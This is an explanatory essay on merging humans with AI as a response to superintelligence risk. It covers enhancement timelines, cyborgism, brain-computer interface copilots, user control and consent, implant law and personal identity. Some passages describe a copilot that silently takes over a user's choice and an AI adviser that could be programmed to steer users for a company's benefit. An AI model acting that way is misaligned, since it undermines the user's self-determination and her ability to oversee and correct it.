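In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed augmentation, which means taking an existing mind with acceptable motives and making it superintelligent. This avoids having to design a machine's motives from scratch, which nobody knows how to do well. If the mind kept its good motives, it would be safer than a machine whose goals nobody fully understood. But Bostrom recognised that the process might corrupt the mind's motives.

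*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, gives a reason to worry that brain emulation, or uploading, could distort a person's values. Structures below the cortex strongly influence what people value, and they are more varied than the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take much more work. A team that copied the cortex well but these structures badly could produce a brilliant mind with distorted values. Even perfect enhancement could change someone's motives, because people revise what they care about when they learn more. A person who became vastly more intelligent might reject her old loyalties for reasons that nobody else could assess.

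Some human motives are already dangerous. A reader commenting on *New cause area*, a post about raising human intelligence, argued that people should fear "unaligned" superintelligent humans as they fear unaligned AI, because emotion, tribalism and bias drive human behaviour. The reader suggested offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted a moral upgrade, but admitted that deciding who defines moral improvement would be hard. Ambitious people today need allies and soldiers, who can refuse to help them, but a superintelligent person might not need anyone's help. If she didn't, her motives would have to be much better than most people's for others to be safe.

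Bostrom's argument also supports enhancing a single mind better than it supports joining two. Strad, a newcomer to writing about AI safety, hopes that an AI that was part of us would have motives "intrinsically tied to ours". But connecting two minds doesn't ensure that they share motives. The Hogan twins, whose brains are joined by a bridge of tissue, still quarrel. The machine part of a merged mind might likewise keep whatever motives its training had given it, even if the human part kept its good ones.

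### Would merging arrive in time?

Merging can protect people from superintelligent AI only if it is ready before that AI arrives. Sutskever told Patel that he expected AI that learns as well as a human, and becomes superhuman as a result, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Much of the recent progress in AI came after that survey.

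The dates for enhancement are even less certain. Benson-Tilsen estimates that an implant would need more than a million connections to make a big difference to problem-solving, far more than today's implants have. He also notes that today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. The projected date for reaching a million connections differs by about sixty years depending on whether Neuralink keeps to its plan or progress follows the historical trend.

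| Development | Possible date | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI that learns like a person and becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 | Sutskever's forecast is right |
| Implant with a million connections | About 2034 | Neuralink keeps up its planned pace |
| Implant with a million connections | 2090s | Progress follows the historical trend |
| Kurzweil's extended neocortex | Around 2045 | Nanobots work safely in the brain |
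| Genetically enhanced children doing research | 2046 to 2051 at the earliest | The method is ready now, which it isn't |

Nobody yet knows how to write ideas into a brain, so a million connections would not amount to a merger. Benson-Tilsen's 2026 *FAQ* on the timing of enhancement suggests that each tenfold increase in electrodes could take several years, and that methods for making adults much more intelligent will probably take decades without an enormous research programme. In Kurzweil's own timetable, AI reaches human level in 2029, so capable AI would exist for 16 years before the full merger.

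Uploading might be a quicker route. A reader's comment on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cited the prediction market Manifold, which gave a 48 per cent chance of brain emulation by 2039. Another comment called such markets weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because they give people strong incentives to bet on the short term.

We can calculate how much AI development would have to slow to give merging a good chance of being ready first. Suppose superintelligent AI has a fixed chance *h* of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, and merging takes *n* years to develop. The chance that merging is ready first is then (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

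| Yearly chance of superintelligent AI | Merging takes 10 years | Merging takes 20 years | Merging takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% |

If merging takes 20 years, giving it a four-in-five chance of arriving before superintelligence would require a worldwide slowdown that held the yearly chance of superintelligence to about 1 per cent throughout. The slowdown would also have to let research on brain interfaces continue, although that research uses AI to decode signals. Governments could probably detect the huge data centres that train the largest models. They would find it much harder to stop people developing new ideas on ordinary computers, as Benson-Tilsen points out in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026).

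The *FAQ* uses the same kind of calculation to argue that slow methods are still worth pursuing. Finishing in 40 years instead of 50 reduces the total risk by about 5 percentage points if the yearly chance is 5 per cent, and by about 1 point if it is 10 per cent. Finishing the research a year sooner is worth as much as extending a pause by a year. This assumes that successful research ends the danger, which is doubtful for merging. But it shows that a pause and enhancement depend on each other, because a pause without a plan for using the time only postpones the problem.

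### Halting AI and making people smarter first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to stop the race to superintelligence and then raise human intelligence by biological means. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, says enhanced people would need to be one or two steps beyond Einstein, not superintelligent, to work out how to align an AI and tell whether their solution was right. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did. An alchemist could recover from being wrong, but they think the first mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone.

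This plan makes better use of Bostrom's argument than merging does, because it makes a smaller change to one human brain and adds no machine with motives of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned", because even the most intelligent people have the same basic social feelings as everyone else. Their *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that people have some chance of recognising who is truly kind. They accept that enhanced researchers might try to seize power, but think the risk is manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution.

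Benson-Tilsen thinks the method most likely to work is germline engineering, creating a child from a cell with chosen genes. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so a person's score has a correlation of about 0.35 with their IQ, which he rounds down to a third. Choosing genes that put the score 10 standard deviations above average would then raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. No living person has a score that high, so the relationship might not hold that far outside the normal range. His goal is many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he estimates at one person in a trillion, and a 50-point gain would take an average child less than halfway there.

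Scientists also can't yet give an engineered cell the chemical markings on its DNA that healthy development requires. The children couldn't consent, and the proposal recalls the history of eugenics, which has made it controversial even among people who worry about AI. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a call for projects on human intelligence amplification, adds that the method can't help anyone already alive and is harder to improve by trial and error. A child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that the method is almost useless if highly capable AI comes within 15 years, though he doubts anyone should be confident it will.

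Enhanced people might also make AI more dangerous. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects arguments against his own position, some of which worry him. More intelligent people would speed up research that depends on difficult ideas, including much of the AI research that is hardest to regulate. They would speed up regulation less, since politicians would still need time to understand the danger and negotiate rules. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) had argued that smarter researchers would see the danger sooner, and that a society with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI. But many very able people already build AI despite the warnings, so intelligence alone may not be enough to stop researchers from taking the risk.

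The plan therefore depends heavily on the halt. *The Problem* says nobody should build superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe, and *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that human enhancement can't run alongside a race to build AI. Even enhanced researchers might need years or decades. The comment on *New cause area* proposed the opposite order, in which today's researchers first build an aligned AI and then use it to develop enhancement quickly and safely. The choice depends mostly on whether people can align a superintelligence without first being enhanced.

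### Cyborgism

In 2023, Nicholas Kees and a writer known as janus proposed cyborgism, which didn't have to wait for new biology or implants. A researcher would work closely with a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. The model might produce a dozen ways to continue her notes on a problem. She would choose the most promising, edit it and ask for a dozen more, returning to an earlier branch if the line of thought failed. In Ashby's terms, the model would generate the possibilities and she would select among them.

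Kees and janus thought that training AI to act as an independent research assistant was dangerous, because it would give the machine goals of its own. They wanted the human to supply all the goals and the model to supply variety and knowledge. They hoped this would speed up work on alignment more than other AI research. Critics doubted that the goals would come only from the human, since the model's suggestions would also influence what she wanted. The method could also be used for work other than alignment, and Kees and janus warned that it might accelerate AI research in general.

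*The Compleat Cybornaut*, a May 2023 guide for newcomers, describes work on cyborgism that year at AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two programmes that train safety researchers. Supporters of cyborgism offered techniques and personal accounts of using them, which can't show that cyborg researchers solve alignment problems faster than others. By 2026, "cyborgism" referred at least as much to a loose community that explores how language models behave as to a plan for aligning them.

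Meanwhile, AI companies put most of their effort into the independent agents that Kees and janus had warned about. An agent can run overnight, while a language model in a cyborg partnership can't continue until a researcher chooses the next branch.

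## Who would control a part-machine mind, and could people refuse one?

A researcher who picks every branch of a language model's output can keep the text from going anywhere she doesn't want. But she may not know why the model offered those branches, and the company that runs it can change or withdraw it. If the AI were joined to her brain, these gaps in her control would affect her thoughts and movements. She would want her actions to come from her own intentions, and she would want to be able to inspect the machine part and overrule it. She would also depend on whoever owned and updated the device. A person could have one of these kinds of control without the others. For example, a paralysed man might move a cursor exactly where he wants, using software he can't examine from a company that may close.

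### Finishing an action and choosing it

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI "copilot" helped four people control a computer cursor and a robotic arm. Three had no impairment, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Software decoded the signals into movements, while the copilot used a camera to track those movements and infer what the person was trying to do.

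In one task, participants moved the cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used the arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man couldn't complete the block task without the AI, but with it he finished in about six and a half minutes. He also did almost four times better on the cursor task with the AI's help, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who commented on the study there, called it a preliminary proof of concept, because it included only one patient and its tasks didn't resemble daily life.

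Fernández also explained that the copilot worked because the movements needed to reach a known goal are often much the same each time, so software can help with them. The hard part is identifying the goal. He thought the AI made the task easier without taking control away from the user. That is a fair description of the block task, because the researchers had set the goal and the man had no preference of his own for the AI to get wrong. At home, a copilot would also have to infer which of several things the man wanted.

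Suppose a woman uses a robotic arm to pick up either a glass of water or a glass of wine. She wants water 90 times out of 100. Her brain signals are noisy, so if the arm follows the decoder that reads them, she gets the drink she wants only 75 times out of 100.

A copilot could do better by also considering her habits. Before it receives any signal, the odds are 9 to 1 that she wants water. A signal for wine is three times as likely when she wants wine as when she wants water, so it reduces the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of water. The copilot therefore gives her water whatever the signal. She gets the right drink 90 times out of 100, but she never gets wine, and her brain activity has no effect on the result.

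This copilot only helps her pick up a glass, yet it has become more accurate by taking over her choice. A better decoder would give the choice back to her. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, a signal for wine would outweigh her habits, and she would usually get wine when she wanted it. A copilot could also ask her what she wanted when the signal did not match her habits, which would take longer but leave the decision with her.

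*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* warns that a patient and a researcher may mean different things by autonomy, one meaning independence and the other self-determination. The woman with the arm is more independent because she can drink without calling a carer, but she has lost some self-determination because she can't depart from her habits. If researchers asked her only whether the device had made her more autonomous, they could miss that loss.

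Engineers can choose how much control to give a device. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes several levels of shared control. At the lowest, the device only passes information from its sensors to the user. Other devices stop in an emergency, steer round obstacles or find much of their own way. Few people would object to a wheelchair that stops at the top of a flight of stairs. But a wheelchair that picks a route also determines which neighbours its user passes, and one that predicts where she wants to go makes some of her decisions about how to spend the day.

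Some designs reduce the user's part to a veto. The brain produces a distinctive signal when a person notices an error, and an AI can learn to change course when it detects that signal. According to *Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy between Human EEG and TD3* (2023), users of these systems can give only two commands, "pass" and "stop", so they can reject what the machine proposes but can't start anything themselves. The paper proposes a more active form of control, in which the person and the AI steer together.

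### Feeling in control

A person with an implant might expect to notice if her actions stopped being her own. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's own actions the sense of agency. Evans, Gale and colleagues tested it in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015). They trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining that they were clenching one hand. The researchers delayed the cursor's movement in some trials, reversed it in others, and sometimes moved the cursor at random. After each trial, people said whether they felt they had been controlling it.

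In the first experiment, people felt in control in 84 per cent of trials when the cursor followed their decoded brain activity without an added delay. This fell to 58 per cent with a delay of 3.75 seconds, and to between 20 and 34 per cent when the cursor moved the opposite way. But across both experiments, people also felt in control in about 39 per cent of the trials in which the cursor moved at random. They tended to feel in control of these random movements when the cursor happened to move mostly the way they intended. How well the decoder had read their brain activity explained almost none of the remaining difference in their answers.

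The woman with the robotic arm would therefore probably feel in control most of the time. When she wanted water and the arm brought it, she would have no reason to suspect that her brain signals had made no difference. She might notice only when she wanted wine and the arm brought water, and even then she might blame herself for not concentrating.

People with implants may be better judges of whether they caused a movement than beginners with an EEG cap. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, studied a man with paralysed limbs who was an expert user of an implant in his motor cortex. When he tried to move his hand, a sleeve of electrodes stimulated his muscles to make the movement. In some trials the sleeve moved his hand the opposite way, and in some a virtual hand on a screen moved the opposite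 way.

He consistently said that he had caused the movement when what he saw and felt both matched the decoded movement, and that he hadn't when neither matched. When sight and touch disagreed, his answers were related to the timing of a slow brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement. So his sense of agency seems to have depended partly on what his brain was doing before he acted, as well as on the result. This is encouraging, but he was one person making simple hand movements. An opening hand is easy to tell from a closing one, whereas an AI might nudge someone towards a thought only slightly different from the one they would have had.

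People can also feel less in control than they are. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people sometimes don't feel in control even when they are the main cause of an action, and that working with a capable AI may weaken the feeling even if their control hasn't changed. Seven people in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* reported only partial or low control over an EEG system and gave the computer some credit for the results.

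A company could use these errors to make its product seem better. *Mine Works Better* describes earlier experiments in which exaggerating people's success with a BCI increased their sense of agency. In one of them, the false feedback helped people who had been doing badly, but those who had been doing well got worse. A device that quietly corrected its user's mistakes could please her while making her less able to control it. To find out how much control she had, someone would have to compare what she intended with what the device did when the two were likely to differ.

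### Who wrote the reply?

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, can't speak because he has ALS. He moves a cursor with the implant and has used the chatbot Grok to help him answer questions on the social network X. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith gave Grok some text and asked it to write full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," Smith said.

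This saves him a lot of effort. At about one bit per character, a 60-character sentence carries around 60 bits of information, while choosing one of four drafts takes only 2. The other 58 have to come from the chatbot or from what Smith has already told it. He loses little by not typing if one of the drafts says what he wanted to say. Otherwise, he has to choose between writing slowly and sending something only close to what he meant.

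Smith sometimes sends an idea that came from the AI. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose the AI's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, and his synthetic voice read it out. He told the story openly and found the idea funny. People often repeat other people's jokes, and a politician is responsible for a speech that someone else wrote. Smith could read the drafts before he sent them, so he had more control than the woman with the robotic arm.

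But a politician chooses her speechwriter and can fire him. Musk runs the companies that make Smith's implant and his chatbot, and he controls the site where Smith posts. Tangermann asks whether Musk could be influencing the answers but gives no evidence that he has. Still, readers can't easily tell how much of Smith's praise for his implant is his own.

Even an implant that only transcribes speech relies partly on a language model's guesses, which *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* describes as beyond the user's control. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* shows how a user can still stay in charge. A man with ALS used a speech and cursor implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and marked 92 per cent of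 them as at least mostly correct. He could judge their accuracy because he knew what he had tried to say.

A merged mind might be unable to make that comparison. Smith can read a draft and decide it isn't what he meant. If an AI put the finished thought straight into his brain, he might have no earlier version of his own to check it against.

### Overruling the machine and answering for it

To overrule the machine part, a person would first have to recognise what it was doing. Skilled users often stop thinking of a device as separate from themselves. *Consent in flux* cites interviews with nine BCI users, one of whom said that after a couple of days of training, a robotic arm had become her own arm. She would say "I moved right" instead of saying that she had moved the computer right. When the system made errors, users tended to blame themselves. This sense of unity makes a device easier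 to use, and supporters of merging want more of it. It also makes faults harder to find, because someone who mistakes a device's error for her own won't ask for a repair.

Erler and Müller recommend that AI advisers always justify their recommendations in detail. This helps if the user has time to read the justification and it gives the real reason for the recommendation. It works less well for a robotic arm that has to act within a second, or for the machine part of a mind that produces thousands of conclusions an hour. In those cases the user would need a quick way to stop the device and a record to examine later.

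An off switch is essential but can be a poor form of control. A man who speaks through an implant loses his speech when he switches it off. Someone who relied on a machine part to remember and reason might not be able to judge whether to turn it back on once it was off.

It is also hard to say who should be held responsible for harm. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* argues that moral responsibility should depend primarily on what a person intended, not on how the action felt to her. This is sensible, given evidence that people's sense of controlling an action can be mistaken. However, the woman with the robotic arm usually wants the water it brings, but her wanting it on that occasion doesn't cause the arm to bring it. If the arm spills the water on a visitor, her intention alone can't settle who is to blame, and it may matter more that she or her doctor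 chose to use the copilot.

Erler and Müller say the makers of a brain-computer interface should be liable when it malfunctions and the user clearly bears no responsibility. They find it harder to judge a harmful command that did come from the user's brain, because it might have been an automatic thought she had little or no control over. People have angry impulses they never act on, and a device that acted too early would remove their chance to hold back. Engineers could reduce this risk by requiring a second, deliberate signal before any dangerous action.

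To separate these cases, courts would need records of what the decoder detected, what the copilot added and which version of the software was running. The records would include data on the customer's brain activity, which is some of the most private information a company could hold about her. But she might need the company to keep that data so she could prove that she hadn't meant to hurt anyone.

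### Who owns the device

Users of the Argus II, a retinal implant, found out how much they depended on its maker, the American company Second Sight. A camera mounted on glasses sent images to a small wearable computer, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw only patterns of light, but some could find a doorway or follow the edge of a pavement. Second Sight stopped making the implants in 2019, and in 2020 it nearly went bankrupt and laid off most of its staff.

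More than 350 people had the company's implants, according to a 2022 investigation by the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. They could no longer count on repairs, replacement parts or technical advice. A Dutch user, Jeroen Perk, lost his artificial vision when his wearable computer broke, and he got it back only because he found spare equipment through his own contacts. He still had the legal right to use the implant, but he couldn't use it without a part that its maker no longer supplied.

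A similar failure could harm the user of a speech implant far more. The man who used his implant for 3,800 hours also did a full-time job with it. A person with a merged mind might lose memories or abilities that she considered her own. One woman already felt she had lost part of herself when she had to give up an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures.

A company that stays in business has power over its users too. Neuralink restored Arbaugh's control of his cursor with a software change, but a later update could also make a device worse or remove a feature. Erler and Müller note that a company could program an AI adviser to steer people towards choices that benefit the company or its partners. Switching brain implants would be harder than switching phones because it would require another operation and perhaps months of training, so a dissatisfied user might have to pay more if the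 company raised the price of its service.

Regulators could make companies set aside money for future support, store parts and software with an independent body, and publish enough technical detail for others to take over that support. These rules would have helped Argus users, but they would do less for someone whose machine part ran on a superintelligent AI in a company's data centre, because no hospital or small repair firm could run a replacement.

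Outsiders are another threat. Erler and Müller mention that someone could steal brain data, take over a device that the brain controls or, if the implant also stimulates the brain, interfere with the user's neural processes. An implant would need security updates for as long as it was in use, so its security would also depend on the maker staying in business.

### The pressure to join

Phoenix predicted that people who refused a brain chip would eventually give in. He doesn't assume that anyone would force them. Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for a promotion worth 10 points to either. Without implants, each has an even chance of getting it, worth 5 points on average. The money, surgery and risk involved in getting an implant take away 3 points. If only one of them has an implant, that person gets the promotion.

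| | Ben has no implant | Ben has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has no implant | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 0, Ben 7 |
| Ana has an implant | Ana 7, Ben 0 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

Ana does better with an implant whether or not Ben has one. She gets 7 points instead of 5 if he doesn't, and 2 instead of 0 if he does. Ben reasons the same way, so both get implants and end up with 2 points each, when they could have had 5 each if neither had one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Ana and Ben both choose freely, but both would have preferred a rule against implants.

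The result depends on how large the advantage is. If an implant raises its owner's chance of winning from a half to *p*, and the prize is worth *V*, the implant is worth (*p* − ½)*V* to Ana whether or not Ben has one. She should get one only if this is more than its cost. If the implant raised her chance to 70 per cent, it would be worth 2 points and cost 3, so neither of them would want it. Today's implants give a healthy office worker no known advantage, so the pressure Phoenix described doesn't exist yet.

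The dilemma also disappears if the implant makes people more productive instead of only helping them beat each other. If it adds 4 points of useful work for each owner, Ana and Ben get 6 points each when both have one, more than the original 5. Reading and writing also give people an advantage over rivals, but hardly anyone wishes that nobody had learned to read, because literacy makes people more productive too.

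Even then, someone could end up worse off. Suppose Ana objects so strongly to having a machine in her brain that the implant takes 8 points from her instead of 3. Once Ben has one, she gets 0 if she refuses and 1 if she accepts. She accepts, and is 4 points worse off than when nobody had an implant, while Ben is 1 point better off. An implant that benefits most people can therefore leave a minority worse off whether they accept it or refuse it.

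Both versions assume that the employer still wants a person. If an AI agent gets the work, Ana and Ben each score 0 without an implant and lose 3 points with one, so refusing is the better choice.

Pressure can also come from people in authority. Erler and Müller expect this mainly in armies, where soldiers must obey orders. An employer might also require staff to wear EEG headsets that monitor their attention, and some schools in China have already tried headbands meant to do the same with pupils. Erler and Müller aren't sure that such a requirement would be wrong in itself, since employers already make people attend training courses. But it might violate cognitive liberty, the freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes, and they think people may have a right to let their minds wander at work.

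Kurzweil has predicted something much worse than losing a promotion. The Nation quotes him as saying that if people choose not to upgrade, "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate". This assumes that unenhanced people can't survive alongside superintelligence, which competition at work doesn't establish.

### Technologies that people have limited

A rule can sometimes free competitors from the dilemma. In 2008 and 2009, swimmers adopted full-body suits made partly or wholly of polyurethane, which reduced drag and helped them float. Anyone who refused to wear one was likely to lose. Swimmers broke 43 world records at the 2009 world championships, and the sport's governing body banned the suits from 2010. In the table, a penalty of more than 2 points for having an implant would work the same way, because neither Ana nor Ben would then gain by getting one.

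A ban was easier in swimming than it would be across a society. A single organisation set the rules, officials could see what people were wearing, and a faster time was valuable only for beating someone else. A government that banned enhancement implants would have to worry about foreign companies and armies that used them. It would also have trouble distinguishing implants that treated poor memory from those that improved good memory.

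Restrictions on changing the genes of future children are a closer parallel, because countries have kept them despite the possible advantages. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. But his method was unsafe and gave the girls no clear benefit. Nobody knows how long the restrictions would last if gene editing were safe and reliably made children more intelligent.

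Public dislike can also stop a product for a while. Google withdrew its Glass headset from the consumer market in 2015, after many people objected to cameras on strangers' faces, but companies now sell AI glasses with cameras. These cases show that people can delay a technology or confine it to certain uses, especially while its benefits are small, though Phoenix's prediction may prove right about some devices.

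### Who could afford one, and who wants one

An implant that gave a large advantage would threaten equality most if only rich people could buy it. They could use their higher earnings to pay for the next upgrade, and the gap would grow. Erler and Müller fear that AI for enhancement could widen existing inequalities within and between countries. The Nation predicts more confidently that the technology elite will never let most people join them. But companies often make more money by selling to everyone, as smartphone makers did.

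Disabled people already face this problem. A Neuralink critic quoted in Fortune argues that the average patient with disabilities will never use the company's implants unless health care systems change. The Argus II cost around $150,000 in the United States, excluding surgery, and had far fewer potential customers than a device for healthy people would.

A lower price wouldn't make access completely equal. Evans and colleagues sent away volunteers who still couldn't control the cursor after several rounds of training. Implants read clearer signals than EEG caps do, but some people might still get less out of them because of how their brains work.

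Cheaper implants could also make refusal harder. Employers can't expect everybody to have an implant if only a few people can afford one. But if a government gives implants away to prevent inequality, people who decline can no longer say they couldn't pay, and employers may start to treat the device as a normal qualification. A public programme would also need to protect people who decline.

Most Americans would rather not have a computer chip in their brain to improve their thinking, at least when the question is hypothetical. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13 per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56 per cent thought it would be bad and the rest were unsure. Asked about themselves, 78 per cent said they would not want a chip. About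 60 per cent expected that most people would feel pressure to get one if chips became common. However, 77 per cent favoured implants that helped paralysed people move.

The survey predates both ChatGPT and Neuralink's first human operation, so opinions may have changed. It also asked about a device that nobody could buy. Some of the 78 per cent might accept an implant if their colleagues had one. That would fit the table, where Ana's best choice may not lead to the world she would prefer. The figures are better evidence that people don't want brain chips to become widespread than that they would refuse one themselves.

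### What the law protects

Medical law already lets a competent adult refuse brain surgery in most situations. New laws on neurotechnology mostly deal with other matters, particularly the information devices collect from the brain.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It covers devices that record or change brain activity. It calls for free and informed consent, protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, and special care with children, and it advises against using neurotechnology on young people for non-medical purposes. It also warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. Free consent requires being able to say no, so the recommendation supports a right to refuse. But it isn't binding, so a worker couldn't use it to sue her employer.

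Chile has the best-known binding protection. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and the law to give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and took the company to court over how it stored his brain data. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment, ordering Emotiv to delete the data and telling the authorities to examine the product.

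A Chilean whose employer forced her to have an implant could plausibly argue that this violated her mental integrity. The Emotiv ruling doesn't settle that, because Girardi chose to use the headset and the dispute was about his data. It offers even less guidance on a person who loses a job to someone with an implant.

In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that added neural data to the sensitive information their privacy laws protect, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California's covers measurements of the whole nervous system, including nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, but excludes information that a company infers from other sources, such as a guess about someone's mood based on her typing. These laws can give people some say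 over what companies do with their data, but they don't regulate what an implant may do to its user's thinking or protect someone who declines one.

In September 2025 three US senators, Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey, introduced the MIND Act. As introduced, the bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and recommend how to protect it. It would not itself create a right to refuse a device.

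In 2006 the US state of Wisconsin made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implanted, and California later banned forcing people to accept implanted identification devices. Legislators were thinking of tags under the skin, but Wisconsin's wording might also cover a brain implant that contained a chip. California's probably wouldn't unless the implant was used for identification.

Even a clear ban on compulsion would not change the situation in the table, because nobody compels Ana or Ben. A stronger law could forbid employers to ask about implants, as American law has restricted their use of genetic information since 2008. But an employer who never asked could still promote whoever did the most work. To protect people who refused implants, governments might have to limit their use in some jobs, or make sure people without them could still vote, study, see a doctor and earn a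 decent living.

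## Would the person who merged still be the same person?

Someone deciding whether to accept an implant would want to know whether she would be the one living with it afterwards. This question is easy to confuse with whether her character would change. When a gentle man becomes short-tempered after a stroke, his wife may say he isn't the same person any more, meaning that his character has changed. But he is still the same individual. He still owns his house and owes his debts, and she visits him in hospital because he is the man she married.

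A twin can have the same character without being the same individual. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead, even though someone exactly like him was alive. So a merged mind might not be the woman who had the surgery even if it talked and joked just like her, and it might be her even if it had outgrown all her tastes.

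### What makes someone the same individual

On the animal view, a person is a living human organism and survives as long as that organism does. Some versions require only that the brain stays alive. A person could therefore survive getting a pacemaker or a brain implant, but replacing the whole brain with silicon would end the person at some point, because a silicon brain isn't a living organ.

Other philosophers think personal identity depends on psychological continuity. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being 5, but she remembers being 50, at 50 she remembered being 25, and so on back to childhood. Overlapping chains of memory, intention and character link her to the child. These chains could in principle continue in a material other than brain tissue.

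Many supporters of merging accept patternism, a computational version of this idea. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt in the magazine Nautilus from one of her books, the philosopher Susan Schneider quotes Kurzweil, who compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water is always changing, but the pattern can last for years. If a person is a pattern of information, that person survives wherever the pattern continues, including in a computer.

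Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person survives as whatever later being continues her most closely, provided that it is close enough and no other being continues her equally closely. He illustrated this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers the Nazis drove out of Austria. If three members kept meeting in Istanbul and all the others died, those three would be the Vienna Circle. But if a larger group also kept meeting in America, the three would be only an offshoot, even though nothing in Istanbul was different.

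Some people believe that each person has a soul, but Chalmers points out that they still need to say when the soul stays, since it might follow the body, the memories or neither. At the other extreme, some philosophers and many Buddhists deny that there is any lasting self. Schneider notes that someone who accepts this may still want to enhance herself because she values adding intelligence to the universe, whoever it belongs to.

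| Theory | Adding a machine part | Replacing the brain gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Animal view | She survives while the organism lives | She dies at some point |
| Psychological continuity | She survives if the chains of memory and character continue | She survives if the new parts keep those chains going |
| Patternism | She survives if her pattern isn't changed too much | She survives, and a separate copy would count as her too |
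| Closest continuer | She survives if nothing else continues her as well | She survives if she has no equal rival |
| Soul | Depends on where the soul goes | Depends on where the soul goes |
| No lasting self | Nobody strictly survives, even overnight | Nobody strictly survives, even overnight |

Philosophers disagree widely about personal identity. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological theory, 17 per cent a biological one, and 12 per cent the view that survival is a further fact, not settled by all the physical and mental facts. In a 2020 survey, about 54 per cent said that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27 per cent said it would be survival.

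### Replacing 1 per cent a month

Chalmers tests these theories on an imaginary man called Dave. Engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that takes in and sends out the same signals as the old tissue. They replace another 1 per cent each month until, after 100 months, no living brain tissue remains. Throughout, Dave behaves just as he would have with his original brain, and he says he feels fine.

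If the Dave of each month is the same individual as the Dave of the month before, then the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave. Anyone who denies this has to name a month in which he died. If a critic picks month 60, the engineers could split that month's work into a thousand smaller steps, and the critic would have to say which one was fatal. The steps could be divided again until each affected only a single neuron, and people lose single neurons all the time without dying.

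This reasoning is less secure than it looks, because it would also imply that things survive when they clearly don't. Suppose someone replaces an apple with wax, 1 per cent at a time. No single replacement destroys the apple, but by the end only wax is left. Dave might likewise die gradually, surviving a little less each month. Chalmers finds that hard to believe. He points out that the body constantly replaces the matter in everyone's brain, and asks whether this would be slowly killing us too. A defender of the animal view can answer that a living body replaces its own molecules as part of staying alive, whereas Dave's circuits aren't alive.

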